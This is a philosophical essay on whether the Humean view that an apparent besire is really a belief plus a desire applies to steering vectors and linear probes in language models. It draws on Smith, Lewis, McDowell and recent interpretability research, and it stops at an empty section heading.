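# The Humean reply to besires and linear representations in language models

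## Besires, the Humean reply, and directions in a network's activations

A besire is a supposed single mental state that is both belief-like and desire-like. Philosophers disagree about whether besires exist. Those who follow David Hume on motivation say they don't, and describe any apparent besire as a belief and a desire that happen to occur together. Language models provide a new kind of test case. Researchers have found patterns in these models' internal activity that track some feature of a text and also change what the model writes next when an experimenter strengthens them. These patterns are vectors, which can always be split into components. The question is whether splitting one supports the Humean reply, undermines it, or does neither.

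### A promise and the two directions of fit

Suppose Ruth has promised to drive her brother to the airport. On the day of the flight, she wakes at five, judges that she must keep the promise, and gets out of bed. Her judgment behaves like a belief, because she would have given it up as no longer true if her brother had released her from the promise overnight. But the judgment also seems to be what motivates her to get up, which is the role of a desire.

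Philosophers distinguish beliefs from desires by direction of fit, an idea that goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). Beliefs are meant to change to fit the world, while desires are meant to change the world to fit them. If Ruth believes there is petrol in the car and the gauge shows empty, she has to give up the belief. If she instead wants there to be petrol in the car, she keeps the desire and drives to the pump.

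*A State of Besire* (2021), an article in *Philosophia*, describes a dispute over how to understand "meant to". Michael Smith, who defends the Humean side, explains direction of fit in terms of tendencies. A belief that p tends to disappear when the person perceives that p is false, while a desire that p tends to persist. Sergio Tenenbaum explains it in terms of standards. He holds that a belief is defective if it does not respond properly to evidence, and a desire is defective if it does not guide us to the good. Smith's account is easier to apply to a neural network, because an experimenter can measure tendencies, and it is far from clear what would make a list of numbers defective.

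A besire is a single state with both directions of fit, and Ruth's judgment is a standard candidate. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, someone who believes racism is wrong wants there to be less racism, not to change whether it is wrong. Similarly, a besire theorist should say that Ruth's judgment is a single state that is belief-like about whether the promise binds her and desire-like about her brother getting to the airport.

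The opposing view, the Humean theory of motivation, holds that action requires both a belief and a desire, and that these are distinct states. Iain Law explains in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit* that, on this theory, no belief or other cognitive state, including knowledge, can move a person to act without a separate desire.

Humean views vary in strength. According to PhilPapers' *desire and motivation*, some rationalists hold that a belief about what morality requires can directly produce a new desire to act on it, without any earlier desire. Neil Sinhababu defends a version of Humeanism that rules this out, on which reasoning can change a desire only if a desire was already among its premises. This dispute matters little for besires, because both sides find two states in Ruth when she gets up, a belief and a desire, and disagree only about where the desire came from.

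The Humean responds to Ruth's case with the factoring reply, on which any apparent besire is a belief plus a desire. Either can in principle exist without the other, so psychology needs no third kind of state.

Ruth believes that she must keep the promise, and she might also have a standing desire to do what she must. The second sentence of the reply relies on separability, the possibility that one of two states occurs without the other. Here, separability would mean that Ruth could make the same judgment just as sincerely and still go back to sleep.

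### Activations, layers and directions

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. It does this in stages called layers. At each layer, the network computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. Researchers treat an activation as a vector, which is a point or an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number in the list. The activation for the word "bank" in a prompt changes between layer 3 and layer 15, as the network combines it with more of the words before it. Any claim about what an activation contains therefore has to specify a layer and a token position.

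A direction is a line in this space along which some feature is thought to vary. In the classic example, from 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues noticed that subtracting the vector for "queen" from the vector for "king" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man". If that holds, the space has something like a gender direction, and moving along it leads from the masculine word to the feminine one.

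The linear representation hypothesis generalises this finding to the view that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. It took its current form in a 2022 paper by Nelson Elhage and colleagues. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 447 new papers using the phrase in 2025 and objected to how loosely people use it. The strong version is that every feature a network uses lies along a direction. This is false as it stands, since some models represent the days of the week as points on a circle and others represent numbers on a spiral. The weak version is that some features lie along directions. It is nearly impossible to refute, because a defender can always say that a counterexample is not one of those features.

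Lee and colleagues prefer to tie each claim to a particular model, layer, feature and set of test data. To show why, they cite a study in which Neel Nanda and colleagues tried to read the state of the board from the activations of a small network trained on records of the board game Othello. A linear method was right 62 to 75 percent of the time about whether a square held a black or a white piece, but 99 percent of the time about whether the piece was "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move. The board was equally present in the network in both cases, but the network did not linearly represent piece color, the feature the researchers tested first.

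*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) partly explains why such directions exist. It models language as governed by hidden yes-or-no concepts (royal or not, male or female) that link a context to the next token. It then proves that, under simplifying assumptions, learning to predict the next token by gradient descent, the standard training method, pushes the vectors for pairs that differ in one concept to differ along one shared direction. Experiments on simulated data and some checks on the LLaMA-2 model agreed with this result.

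Jiang and colleagues also define a "matched" representation. A concept can have one direction among the vectors that encode contexts and another among the vectors that encode possible next tokens, and its representation is matched when the two directions are the same. Loosely, the first direction concerns what the text so far has established and the second concerns what the model is about to write, and the definition allows them to differ.

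### Reading a direction and pushing along it

The usual tool for reading features from activations is the linear probe. It multiplies each entry of an activation h by the matching weight in a list w, adds the products (this sum is the dot product, w·h) and a constant b, and classifies the feature as present if the total is above zero. Friedman and Duede (2026) describe the procedure for truth in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*. A researcher feeds the model sentences such as "China is bigger than the Vatican" and "Russia is smaller than Hungary", stores the activations at one layer, labels them true or false, and fits the weights to predict the labels from the activations alone. If the probe then labels new sentences correctly, the researcher infers that the model represents truth at that layer.

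The inference can go wrong. Friedman and Duede describe an early truth classifier that was trained on affirmative statements and failed on negated ones, so it was not detecting truth in general.

A cruder way to find a direction is to take the mean difference, which is the average activation with a feature minus the average without it. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) build their vectors from such differences in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*, comparing activations on inputs with and without an instruction.

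They then use the result to steer the model, adding a vector to its activations while it runs in order to change its output. If v is this steering vector and α sets its strength, the network continues from h + αv instead of h. (Jiang and colleagues call the difference itself a "steering vector", whether or not anyone adds it to anything.) In the most famous demonstration, Anthropic researchers amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model's answers drifted towards the bridge. Steering rarely changes only one thing, and its "side effect" is how much it changes the model's predictions on unrelated text.

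So there are two claims one might make about a concept and a direction, and Lee and colleagues, following earlier work by Kiho Park and others, keep them apart. The measurement claim is that a linear probe can read the concept. The intervention claim is that adding a vector can change it. It is easy to slide from one to the other, because a little algebra seems to join them. Suppose one takes the reading along v itself, as h·v. After steering, the reading is

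(h + αv)·v = h·v + α(v·v).

With h = (2, 1), v = (3, 4) and α = 0.5, adding αv to h raises the reading along v from 10 to 22.5. Adding a positive multiple of a direction always raises the reading along it, by an amount one can compute in advance. This follows from arithmetic and would hold even for a vector of random numbers, so it doesn't show whether the change affects the rest of the network.

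At the last layer, the algebra does determine the output directly. The model scores each candidate token by the dot product of h with a fixed vector for that token, then converts the scores into probabilities. The logarithm of the odds of "queen" against "king" is h·(u_queen − u_king), where u_queen and u_king are the fixed vectors for those tokens. A probe along the difference between these vectors measures the model's odds between the two words, and a push along it shifts the same odds.

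But in the experiments, the clearest directions mostly appear in the middle of the network, where the guarantee no longer holds because later layers process the activation before the model outputs a word. A probe fitted to labelled examples also has its own weights w, which need not point in the same direction as v. Steering by adding αv to the activation changes the probe's reading by α(w·v), which may be large, small or zero.

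Lee and colleagues restate the contrast as one between formation and use. Formation concerns whether the input makes a feature readable in the activation, while use concerns whether later computation draws on that feature to produce the output. They call the two claims logically distinct, and a good probe on its own establishes only formation.

### Where the besire comes in

Both claims hold for some directions. The survey cites work by Isha Agarwal and colleagues on hallucination, persuasion, pessimism, refusal, sycophancy and truthfulness in a 28-layer model. Probing and steering both worked best at the fifteenth layer. Other groups report similar results for sentiment and political perspective, also in the middle layers.

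The instruction vectors of Stolfo and colleagues are the closest parallel to Ruth and her promise. When a prompt asks for an answer in a certain format, the model's activations differ from those for the same prompt without the request. This difference tracks whether the request is in the text, and adding it back as a steering vector makes the model keep to the format more reliably. The same vector seems both to register a request and to produce compliance with it. Its formation resembles a belief's direction of fit because the activation changes to suit the input, while its use resembles a desire's because the output changes to suit the activation. Someone who knows the term "besire" will therefore want to apply it here.

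A state that affects the output is not necessarily desire-like, because beliefs also affect what people do. Friedman and Duede adopt Daniel Herrmann and Ben Levinstein's four conditions for belief in a language model: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subject matters, and use, meaning that the representation has to help generate what the system does. A direction that can be used both to read the model's state and to steer its output could meet all four and be a plain belief. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) goes further and models steering itself as a change in what the model believes. On that account, the format vector makes the model more confident that it is in a situation where such answers are to be expected, and the explanation does not require a desire.

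Evaluative representations are a more promising place to look for the desire-like side. They represent how favourable something is to the model in its context, rather than a descriptive property of it. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* reports a search for these representations. A model chose between pairs of tasks, its choices were converted into a utility score for each task, and linear probes were trained to predict the scores from activations. The scores were stable, correlating at 0.94 with those from three repeat runs. However, a probe that predicts choices falls under the measurement claim, so the same question about use applies to it.

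It is also unclear whether "belief" and "desire" are the right words for anything in a network at all. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) found that talk of beliefs did not necessarily suit early models but predicts the behaviour of highly capable ones well. This gives some support for using the word, but does not show which vectors, if any, are the beliefs. David Chalmers makes the related point in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that knowing which concepts are active in a system is not enough to know its attitudes. A model may represent rain without believing that it is raining or wanting it to rain.

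No published work appears to apply the factoring reply, or the idea of a besire, to a neural network. Friedman and Duede come closest, but the method they describe leaves out besires. In the common method, as they reconstruct it, researchers compare a candidate representation with lists of features typical of belief, desire and intention, and label it only if it fits "exactly one" list. A representation that fitted the lists for both belief and desire would get no label. Applying the Humean reply to activation vectors is therefore an inference from two separate literatures, and is not endorsed in either.

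Any steering vector v can be written as the sum of a part along a probe's weights w and a part at right angles to w. If v is (3, 4) and w points along the first axis, the parts are (3, 0) and (0, 4). The first part changes the probe's reading and the second doesn't. This makes it tempting to call the first part the belief and the second the desire, and to conclude that the apparent besire has split into the two, as the Humean said it would.

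There are three possible answers to whether that conclusion follows. One is that splitting supports the Humean reply. If an experimenter can change what the model registers without changing what it does, and can also do the reverse, then the two roles belonged to two states all along, and the network is an actual case of the separability that Humeans usually have to imagine. Writing a vector as the sum (3, 0) + (0, 4) is not enough to establish this, because each part must also do its own job when the other is missing.

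The opposite answer is that the networks count against the Humean reply. On this view, the important cases are those in which a single direction both registers something and affects behavior, and weakening the first role always weakens the second. An anti-Humean can add that a state's having two roles is no reason to expect it to have two parts.

On the last answer, splitting cannot decide the matter. Any vector is a sum of other vectors in infinitely many ways, and nothing in the arithmetic identifies any of the pieces as a belief. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) gives this position some philosophical support, since even on theories that identify beliefs with internal representations, a representation counts as a belief only because of its role in the whole system, which usually includes how it interacts with desires. If so, no component could qualify as the belief by itself.

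The answers differ most when the direction that best detects a feature is not the one that best changes behaviour. Suppose one vector best detects a formatting request in a prompt, and a different vector is best at making the model comply. A Humean will be inclined to count two states. That conclusion is justified only if the difference between the vectors reflects a difference in the network. It might instead result from the experimenter fitting one vector to a labelling task and the other to a change in output.

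## The Humean view: an apparent besire is a belief and a desire that can come apart

### Why action takes a desire

Michael Smith gave the most influential defence of the factoring reply in *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987) and developed it in his book *The Moral Problem* (1994). He begins with motivating reasons, which explain why someone acts, whether or not they justify the action. Christian Williams, in a prize-winning undergraduate paper, gives the example of a man who mistakes a customer behind a shop counter for the clerk and hands them a hundred dollars. Nothing justifies handing over the money, but the man still has a motivating reason to do it.

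On Smith's account, a motivating reason consists of a desire for some outcome and a belief that the action would bring it about. The man wants the goods and believes that paying will get them. Ruth wants her brother to reach the airport and believes that getting up now will get him there. *Clearing conceptual space for cognitivist motivational internalism* (Bromwich, 2009) sets out Smith's argument that one of the two states must be a desire. Anyone who has a motivating reason has a goal, and to have a goal is to be in a state that the world must fit. Smith holds that a desire is simply a state with this direction of fit, so anyone with a motivating reason has a desire.

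"Desire" has a very broad sense in this argument. According to the MIT OpenCourseWare notes, Smith is not troubled that hopes and wishes have the same direction of fit as desires. He restates the theory in terms of "pro-attitudes", a term that covers them all.

A desire in this sense need not feel like one either. In *Desire as Belief* (1988), David Lewis imagines that you have to vote on a job in your department. Neiss is an affable old friend, while Meane is the opposite but slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane. A belief about what would be good seems to have moved you against all your desires. Lewis replies that some desires are warm and others cold, and that your desire to hire the best candidate is a cold one. Ruth may likewise have a cold desire to leave her bed at five in the morning without having a warm one.

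But Smith's conclusion establishes less as the word "desire" becomes broader. A besire theorist can agree that Ruth is in a state that the world must fit, but say that this state is her judgment about the promise. Smith therefore also needs to show that a belief could not be such a state.

### One state, one content

Smith argues for this from the tendencies he thinks define the two directions of fit. If a single state were both a belief that there is petrol in the car and a desire for there to be some, then when the person saw an empty gauge, it would tend to disappear, as a belief, and also tend to persist, as a desire. He calls such a state "plain incoherent".

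This argument works against a state that is belief-like and desire-like about the same thing, but besire theorists don't usually propose such a state. As Bromwich objects, the belief-like and desire-like sides of a moral judgment have different contents, so the tendencies Smith describes never conflict.

In *Against a Besire Theory of Moral Judgment*, Park (2013) finds the same proposal in Margaret Little and Sergio Tenenbaum and calls it the sophisticated version of the theory. On the simple version, which Park doubts any sensible besire theorist would hold, Ruth would want to make her promise binding. On the sophisticated version, she wants to act as the promise requires. Seeing her brother still on the doorstep with his suitcase gives her no reason to drop her belief about the promise and sustains her desire to keep it, so she can coherently have both.

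Park, who rejects besires, adds that Smith's test cannot distinguish the two sides in the sophisticated version. If Ruth learns that her brother has released her from her promise, she stops believing that it binds her and stops wanting to act as if it did. The perception that p is false removes both, as one would expect if they were a single state.

Smith's incoherence argument therefore defeats only the simple version. To defeat the other version, a Humean has to find a different kind of change, one that removes the desire but not the belief, so the debate turns to whether the two can be separated.

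### The listless agent

Depression seems to be such a change. Suppose that Ruth, after some terrible months, wakes at five on the day of the flight. She remembers the promise, could explain to anyone why she must keep it, and thinks her brother would be right to be angry if she didn't. None of this moves her, and she stays in bed. Smith takes cases like this from Michael Stocker's *Desiring the Bad* (1979), and treats it as a commonplace that depression can remove people's motivation while leaving their view of what is right intact. The argument from such cases has four steps:

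1. If Ruth's judgment is a besire, then her belief about the promise and her motivation to keep it are the same state.
2. No state can occur without itself, so it would be impossible for anyone to have that belief and lack that motivation.
3. A listless person can have the belief and lack the motivation.
4. The belief and the motivation are therefore two states.

The second step explains why the argument needs so little evidence. Smith writes that, for a besire theorist, the two sides of a besire cannot exist separately, "not even modally", which means that they could not do so in any possible circumstances. One possible case of separation is enough to refute this claim, even if listlessness is rare and Ruth gets up on all the other mornings of her life.

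A besire theorist might claim instead that only virtuous people have besires, since they reliably do what they judge to be right. Smith believes he has a "knockdown" answer to this. If a virtuous person's moral knowledge were a besire, she could not lose the motivation while keeping the knowledge. He finds this incredible, because even a virtuous person can suffer from weakness of will and see the facts as clearly as ever without being moved by them. A simpler explanation of her usual reliability is that virtuous people have certain desires.

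The argument's weak point is its third step. Bromwich denies that depression leaves the judgment intact. Alfred Mele tried to support the step with a thought experiment, which Smith (1997) describes in a commentary. On an imaginary planet, most adults have a lasting general desire to do what morality requires, and they never try to do what it requires without that desire. One woman falls into a deep depression after a trauma and reports that she no longer has any motivation to do what she believes is her duty. Psychologists give her lie-detector tests, brain scans and behavioural tests, and all the results suggest that she has the belief and lacks the desire. If the story is coherent, moral belief without motivation is possible.

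Smith has two reservations about the story, even though it favours separability. First, a besire theorist should object before the woman falls ill. On the besire theory, believing that an act is a duty is already a desire to do it, so the general desire that Mele gives his planet's inhabitants is redundant. Second, the story may prove too much. If we replace the depressed woman with a perfectly rational one and keep the test results, the new story seems just as coherent. It would then refute the more modest view that moral beliefs motivate people insofar as they are rational, which is close to Smith's own view.

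The second reservation is a problem for Smith but not for Humeans in general, many of whom accept that a rational person could be indifferent to morality. The first matters more here. Mele builds a separate desire into the planet and then removes it, so someone who doubts that moral motivation ever depends on a separate desire can fairly ask for a case without that assumption.

In Park's more ordinary example, you are thirsty, believe there is water in the refrigerator, and are about to open it when you notice a bottle on the table and drink that instead. You still believe there is water in the refrigerator, but you no longer desire to act on that belief by opening the door. The belief and the desire also vary in strength independently. You might be unsure about the water but desperate to look if you have poor eyesight and a terrible thirst, or certain about it and not care if you have good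 eyesight and no thirst.

The example shows how a belief and a desire can respond to different causes. However, few besire theorists think that beliefs about refrigerators are besires. Bromwich is an exception, and holds that every belief can motivate. The rest can agree with Park about the water and still hold that moral judgments are different. The Humean has to return to the listless agent to address Ruth's promise.

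Park reports that Nick Zangwill tried to make the Humean case without appealing to listlessness. In his example, two people are equally sure that it is wrong to take a bribe, and neither is depressed or irrational, but one refuses the bribe and the other takes it. Zangwill concludes that they have the same belief but different desires. Park thinks a besire theorist can answer that a besire has two magnitudes, a degree of confidence and a strength of motivation, and that the two people differ only in the second. But if the strength of motivation could fall to zero while the confidence stayed high, the person would be like Ruth in bed, and a besire with two independent magnitudes would be hard to distinguish from a belief and a desire.

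### Lewis's proof

Lewis's *Desire as Belief* also supports the Humean, with a proof about ideally rational agents. The proof is against the thesis that such an agent desires a thing exactly as much as she believes it to be good, or V(A) = C(Â), where V(A) is how desirable she finds A on a scale from 0 to 1, C is her degree of belief, and Â is the proposition that A is good. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, explain a later and simpler version of the proof. For example, let A be Meane's getting the job, and suppose that the agent gives a probability of 0.25 to each combination of his getting it or not and its being good or not. Both sides of the equation are then 0.5. New evidence about the case in which he doesn't get the job leads her to move 0.2 from "it would be bad" to "it would be good". Her total belief that it would be good rises to 0.7, but V(A) stays at 0.5, because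 it depends only on the possibilities in which he gets the job. Lewis took the thesis to cover states that are at once beliefs and desires, so his proof counts against any besire whose two strengths must always match. It doesn't count against other besires, including the kind with two magnitudes, and Lewis himself claimed to answer only "one sort of opponent". Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, replaces the thesis with one on which desire matches expected goodness, and finds no conflict with decision theory. Hájek and Pettit avoid the proof by letting Â change with the agent's state of mind. Another way out, according to *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory* (1997), is to hold that the result applies only to hyper-idealised agents. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, argues that the proof is unsound. Because Ruth is not ideally rational on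 any morning, the Humean still has to rely on separability in her case.

### How much factoring the Humean needs

The claim that a besire "factors" into a belief and a desire has versions of very different strength. The weakest version is that the state can be described as a pair, which is nearly always possible. Williams imagines a man called Joe who believes it would be nice if his house were purple. The belief is enough to send him out for paint, but he would give it up if a computer model showed him how ugly the result would be. Williams offers this as a single state with both directions of fit. A Humean can redescribe it as Joe's desire for a purple house together with his belief that he desires one. Both descriptions fit everything Joe does in the story, so the fact that a Humean can redescribe the state this way doesn't show that the redescription is right. Park even defines a besire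 as a unitary state that comprises a belief and a desire, so a besire theorist has no reason to object to describing it as a pair.

The Humean needs the stronger claim of separability, that each member of the pair could occur without the other. Smith's *The Refined Moral Problem* restates the Humean theory using Hume's phrase for belief and desire, "distinct existences". Hume held that there are no necessary connections between distinct things, and Hájek and Pettit point out that he applied this to mental states as strictly as to external events. If belief and desire are distinct in his sense, it must be possible to have either one alone.

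The listless agent is only an example of the belief without the desire. An example of the desire without the belief is easier to find. Ruth could want to drive her brother to the airport because she enjoys his company, even if she had promised him nothing. The Humean should still insist on both cases. If the belief could occur without the motivation but the motivation could never occur without the belief, the motivation might be just a feature of some beliefs, as vividness is, and not a second state.

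The strongest claim is that the belief and the desire have different physical bases. Park argues for something like it, noting that signals along the optic nerve produce the belief about the refrigerator, while the body's lack of water produces the desire. Park also cites a study by Jung Hoon Sul and colleagues (2011) of a region of the rat brain that is active when rats choose between actions with different rewards. Park hopes neuroscientists will find a region in humans that is active when people are motivated to save a drowning child, and inactive when they merely believe that saving the child is right.

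Finding that the belief and the desire have different physical bases would be good evidence for the Humean, but the factoring reply doesn't depend on it. Two states could share a physical basis and still be separable, just as two programs can run on one chip and a user can close either without closing the other. The finding also wouldn't be conclusive, because the physical basis of a single state might extend over several regions. Different physical bases matter to the argument mainly because they make it more likely that something could change one state without changing the other.

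### What the Humean should expect in a network

Smith, Park and Lewis wrote about people, not language models. The predictions that follow extend their reasoning to models. A Humean who thinks that models have no beliefs or desires could reject all of these predictions.

A model might have a vector that registers a prompt's request for an answer in capital letters and also makes the model comply when an experimenter adds it, as with the formatting vectors of Stolfo and colleagues. The besire theorist's point about contents applies here too. The belief-like side has the content that the prompt asks for capitals, while the desire-like side has the content that the answer is to be in capitals.

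The Humean should predict that the vector has a tracking component and a motivating component. Smith's tendencies suggest a test for each. The tracking component should disappear when the experimenter deletes the request from the prompt. The model should also be able to use it for purposes other than compliance, such as answering the question "Did the user ask for capitals?" The motivating component should persist when the answer falls short of the goal. If the experimenter inserts a few lower-case words into a half-finished answer, the model should go back to capitals.

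Finding both tendencies would not yet separate the components, because a single besire would have them as well. Deleting the request would not separate them either, since it would probably remove both the tracking and the compliance, as her brother's release removes both Ruth's belief and her desire. The Humean needs an intervention that works like depression, leaving the model able to report that the user asked for capitals, and to use that fact in other ways, while it answers in lower case with no inclination to do otherwise. Another intervention should make the model write in capitals while it still correctly reports that nobody asked for them. Whether experimenters can do this is a question for later, but they would have to test the model's behaviour as well as its internal states, as the psychologists on Mele's planet combined brain scans with behavioural tests. An unchanged reading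 on a linear probe is not enough, since arithmetic alone can guarantee it.

A further prediction comes from Smith's account of motivating reasons, on which a belief leads to different actions when it occurs with different desires. If Ruth believes that the flight leaves at eight and wants her brother to catch it, she sets an alarm. If they have quarrelled and she wants him to miss it, she uses the same belief to decide how long to stay in bed. Suppose one copy of a model is instructed to follow every formatting request, and a second copy is instructed to do the reverse. Strengthening the tracking component should produce capitals in the first copy and lower case in the second. Strengthening the motivating component should push both copies towards capitals. A besire theorist would not expect this contrast, because if the motivation is part of the state that registers the request, strengthening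 that state should push even the second copy towards capitals to some extent, although its instructions might outweigh the push.

A tracking component and a motivating component could be distinct and still share a layer and every neuron in it. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, −3) are at right angles, and each uses both entries of the activation. However, writing the original vector as a sum of two others is only the weakest kind of factoring, the redescription that a besire theorist can accept.

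One clean separation would support the factoring reply for that model and that feature, since the Humean claims only that the two components can be separated. A failed attempt would be much weaker evidence against it, because the experimenter might have chosen the wrong layer or the wrong vector. But an experimenter can change any number in a network's activations, and nobody has that kind of control over Ruth. If attempts kept failing across many layers and methods, the Humean would have to explain why two supposedly distinct states never separate, even under that much control.

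## The anti-Humean view: a state with two roles need not have two parts

### Two roles, one state

The Humean starts from two roles and looks for two things to fill them. A defender of besires can object to this step before the discussion turns to depression. The metal strip in an old thermostat bends as the room cools, so its shape tracks the temperature, and when it has bent far enough it closes a switch that turns on the heating. Tracking the temperature resembles the role of a belief, and turning on the heating resembles the role of a desire. The strip fills both roles by bending. It does have two parts, a layer of brass bonded to a layer of steel, but the roles are not divided between them. If you peeled the layers apart, each would only get slightly longer or shorter as the temperature changed, and neither would close the switch.

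*Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?*, a chapter in the collection *The Nature of Desire*, makes a similar point about direction of fit. Direction of fit distinguishes two roles, sensitivity to evidence and the power to motivate, and one state can have both. It cannot simply distinguish beliefs from desires, because intentions and memories have a direction of fit too. The chapter defends the view that wanting to do something just is believing that you have a reason to do it. This would explain why someone who wants to vote Conservative may stop wanting to when a friend convinces them that there is no good reason to. "Belief" and "desire" are then two names for one state, like the different names people might use for the same penknife. The thermostat strip is a better comparison, because a penknife's blade and corkscrew are separate parts and either can snap off without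 the other.

How well the factoring reply works depends on what a besire is taken to be. Edwards (2011), in *The Many Faces of Besire Theory*, distinguishes four conceptions. A besire might be both a belief and a desire, a special belief that motivates without any desire, a special desire that represents how things are, or a state that is neither but plays the roles of both. Edwards's example of the last is pity, as Linda Zagzebski describes it. Someone who says "She is pitiful" makes a claim that can be true or false, and also expresses an emotion that already motivates them. The factoring reply is most natural against the first conception, which already includes both a belief and a desire. Against the second, the Humean has to find a desire in a state that is defined as motivating without one.

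Even on the first conception, the Humean has to do more than find a belief and a desire. Edwards quotes Nick Zangwill, who rejects besires, as saying that they are "not supposed to be gerrymandered mereological sums of two states". A mereological sum is just some things taken together, such as Ruth's left shoe and the moon. The Humean has to show that Ruth's belief and desire are no more unified than the shoe and the moon, and the main argument for this is that the belief and desire are separable.

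### Whether the listless person sees the same thing

McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, considers an argument much like the one from listlessness and accepts most of it. In his example, a kind person reliably notices when a situation calls for kindness, and noticing this is her whole reason for acting. If she also needed the reward of a good reputation to motivate her, the act would not be kind. McDowell therefore identifies the virtue with the ability to notice, which he calls a sort of perceptual capacity.

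He then raises a problem for this view. Suppose someone else sees the situation exactly as the kind person does but doesn't act. Then seeing it that way isn't enough to explain why the kind person acts, and she must have "an extra component" that the other person lacks. A Humean would call that component a desire.

McDowell does not dispute the inference, but he denies that anyone could see exactly what the kind person sees and do nothing. Following Aristotle, he allows that the other person may perceive it "in a way", but holds that a desire to do otherwise has clouded his appreciation of it. On his view, the difference between them is a defect in the other person's perception, not something extra in the kind person.

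This depends on a demanding idea of virtue. On McDowell's account, a courageous person's view of the situation "silences" the danger, so that she doesn't see it as a reason to run away at all, not even one that her duty outweighs. Someone who is tempted to run away but resists is only continent, and does not fully share her perception.

A defender of besires can describe Ruth in the same way. On a good morning, the warmth of the bed does not strike her as a reason to stay in it. After her terrible months, she can still recite the facts about the promise, but she no longer sees them as she did, so her judgment has not survived intact. David McNaughton, who calls besires "Janus-like" in *Moral Vision* (1988), has defended a related view of desire. In *Virtue as knowledge*, Little (1997) discusses objections to identifying virtue with knowledge.

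McDowell blames the clouding on a competing desire, but the listless Ruth may not have one, so the reply needs another cause. Bromwich suggests that depression itself affects how people think. She cites clinical studies in which depressed people had irrational thoughts and viewed themselves, their surroundings and their future too negatively. She replies to Smith that the only commonplace fact is that depressed people say they still judge as they did before.

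She is right that Smith needs evidence here, but the distortions she cites do not obviously affect the judgment in question. Ruth could be far too gloomy about her future and still be clear about what she owes her brother. If Ruth lies in bed feeling guilty about letting him down, she seems, if anything, too aware of her promise.

A Humean can also grant that Ruth's perception has changed and explain the change by the loss of a desire. In *Virtue, Desire, and Silencing Reasons*, Sinhababu compares the way moral reasons stand out to a virtuous person with the way food stands out to a hungry one. A desire to do right draws your attention to the promise, just as hunger draws it to the bakery across the street. If depression removes that desire, the promise will also stop standing out.

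To decide between these explanations, we would need evidence of a change in Ruth's perception other than her failure to get up. If she overlooks facts about the promise, or misjudges how much her brother will mind, McDowell has some independent evidence. If she answers every question as well as before but stays in bed, calling her perception "clouded" seems to be just another way of saying that she is unmoved.

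The chapter on desires and reasons responds differently, arguing that Ruth has kept the desire as well as the belief. On its account, a desire has the power to motivate but doesn't always do so, just as beer has the power to make people drunk but doesn't always do so. In the chapter's example, Sally knows that she has very good reasons to give up smoking, but she carries on. If you asked her whether she would prefer to stop, she would surely say yes. Ruth might likewise say that of course she wants her brother to catch his flight. In that case, her depression has kept her desire from leading to action, but it has not separated that desire from her belief.

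This answers many descriptions of listlessness well, including those where the person is distressed at being unable to act. The Humean needs a version where Ruth sincerely says that she no longer cares whether her brother gets to the airport. A besire theorist could insist that she still has an unexercised desire, but would then have to explain what could be evidence for it.

### From one person's state to another's

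Another reply accepts that the listless Ruth has the belief without the desire, but denies that a motivated person's state must therefore have two parts. The existence of rowing boats, which float but can't be driven on a road, doesn't show that an amphibious car is a boat with a car attached. Similarly, one person might have a plain belief that a promise binds her while another has a besire with the same content, and the besire need not contain the plain belief as a part. Smith's argument assumes that the two people are in the same state because they make the same judgment.

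The reply also works for one person at two times. Ruth's judgment might have been a besire in June and a plain belief by November. Bromwich suggests in a note how this could happen. On a dispositional account, to believe something is to have a range of dispositions to act, infer, feel and expect things accordingly. A belief might survive the loss of one or more of these if enough of the others remained, so Ruth could lose the disposition to act and still have the belief. Her judgment need not have lost a component, just as a knife can go blunt without having a component removed.

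Bromwich doesn't adopt this suggestion, because it weakens the intuition she set out to defend, that moral judgment motivates by its nature. Anyone who accepts the suggestion has to give up the claim that whoever judges an act to be right is moved to do it.

Defenders of besires also have to say how a besire differs from a plain belief with the same content. If the only difference is that the besire motivates, the Humean will say that the difference is a desire. Ruth would defend her judgment with the same reasons in June and November, and would give it up on the same evidence. It is simpler to suppose that she kept one belief throughout than that one kind of state replaced another without changing how she reasons.

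However, the example of the blunt knife is simple too. To rule it out, the Humean needs a case of the motivation without the belief, which is the other half of separability. Ruth might want to drive her brother because she enjoys his company, but an anti-Humean can say that this is a different motivation from wanting to do as she promised. A better case is a standing desire to keep her promises, which she could have on a day when she had made none.

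### Hope

*A State of Besire* gives a different argument against factoring, claiming that a person can have both the belief and the desire and still lack the besire. Its example of a besire is hope, which is like desire because it aims at its own fulfilment and like belief because it can be groundless. A self-published novelist who has sold hardly any books has no grounds for hoping to win a Nobel Prize, though merely wishing for it would not be groundless in that way.

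Vera and Alex each get a lottery ticket for their birthday. Both want to win and believe that they might but probably won't. Alex keeps thinking about what he would buy and looks forward to the draw, while Vera thinks the chance is too small to get her hopes up. They share the belief and the desire, but only Alex hopes to win, so hope must be more than that belief and desire together.

The Humean can reply that Vera and Alex differ in other ways. Vera has a further desire, to avoid disappointment, and Alex keeps directing his attention to the prize. Hope might then be a belief, a desire and a habit of attention. If so, the example refutes the claim that every apparent besire is only a belief and a desire, but it doesn't show that hope is a single state with both directions of fit. It is also hard to find a parallel in Ruth's case. If she believes that the promise binds her and wants to do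 as it requires, it isn't clear what else she could be missing.

### Thirst as a perception

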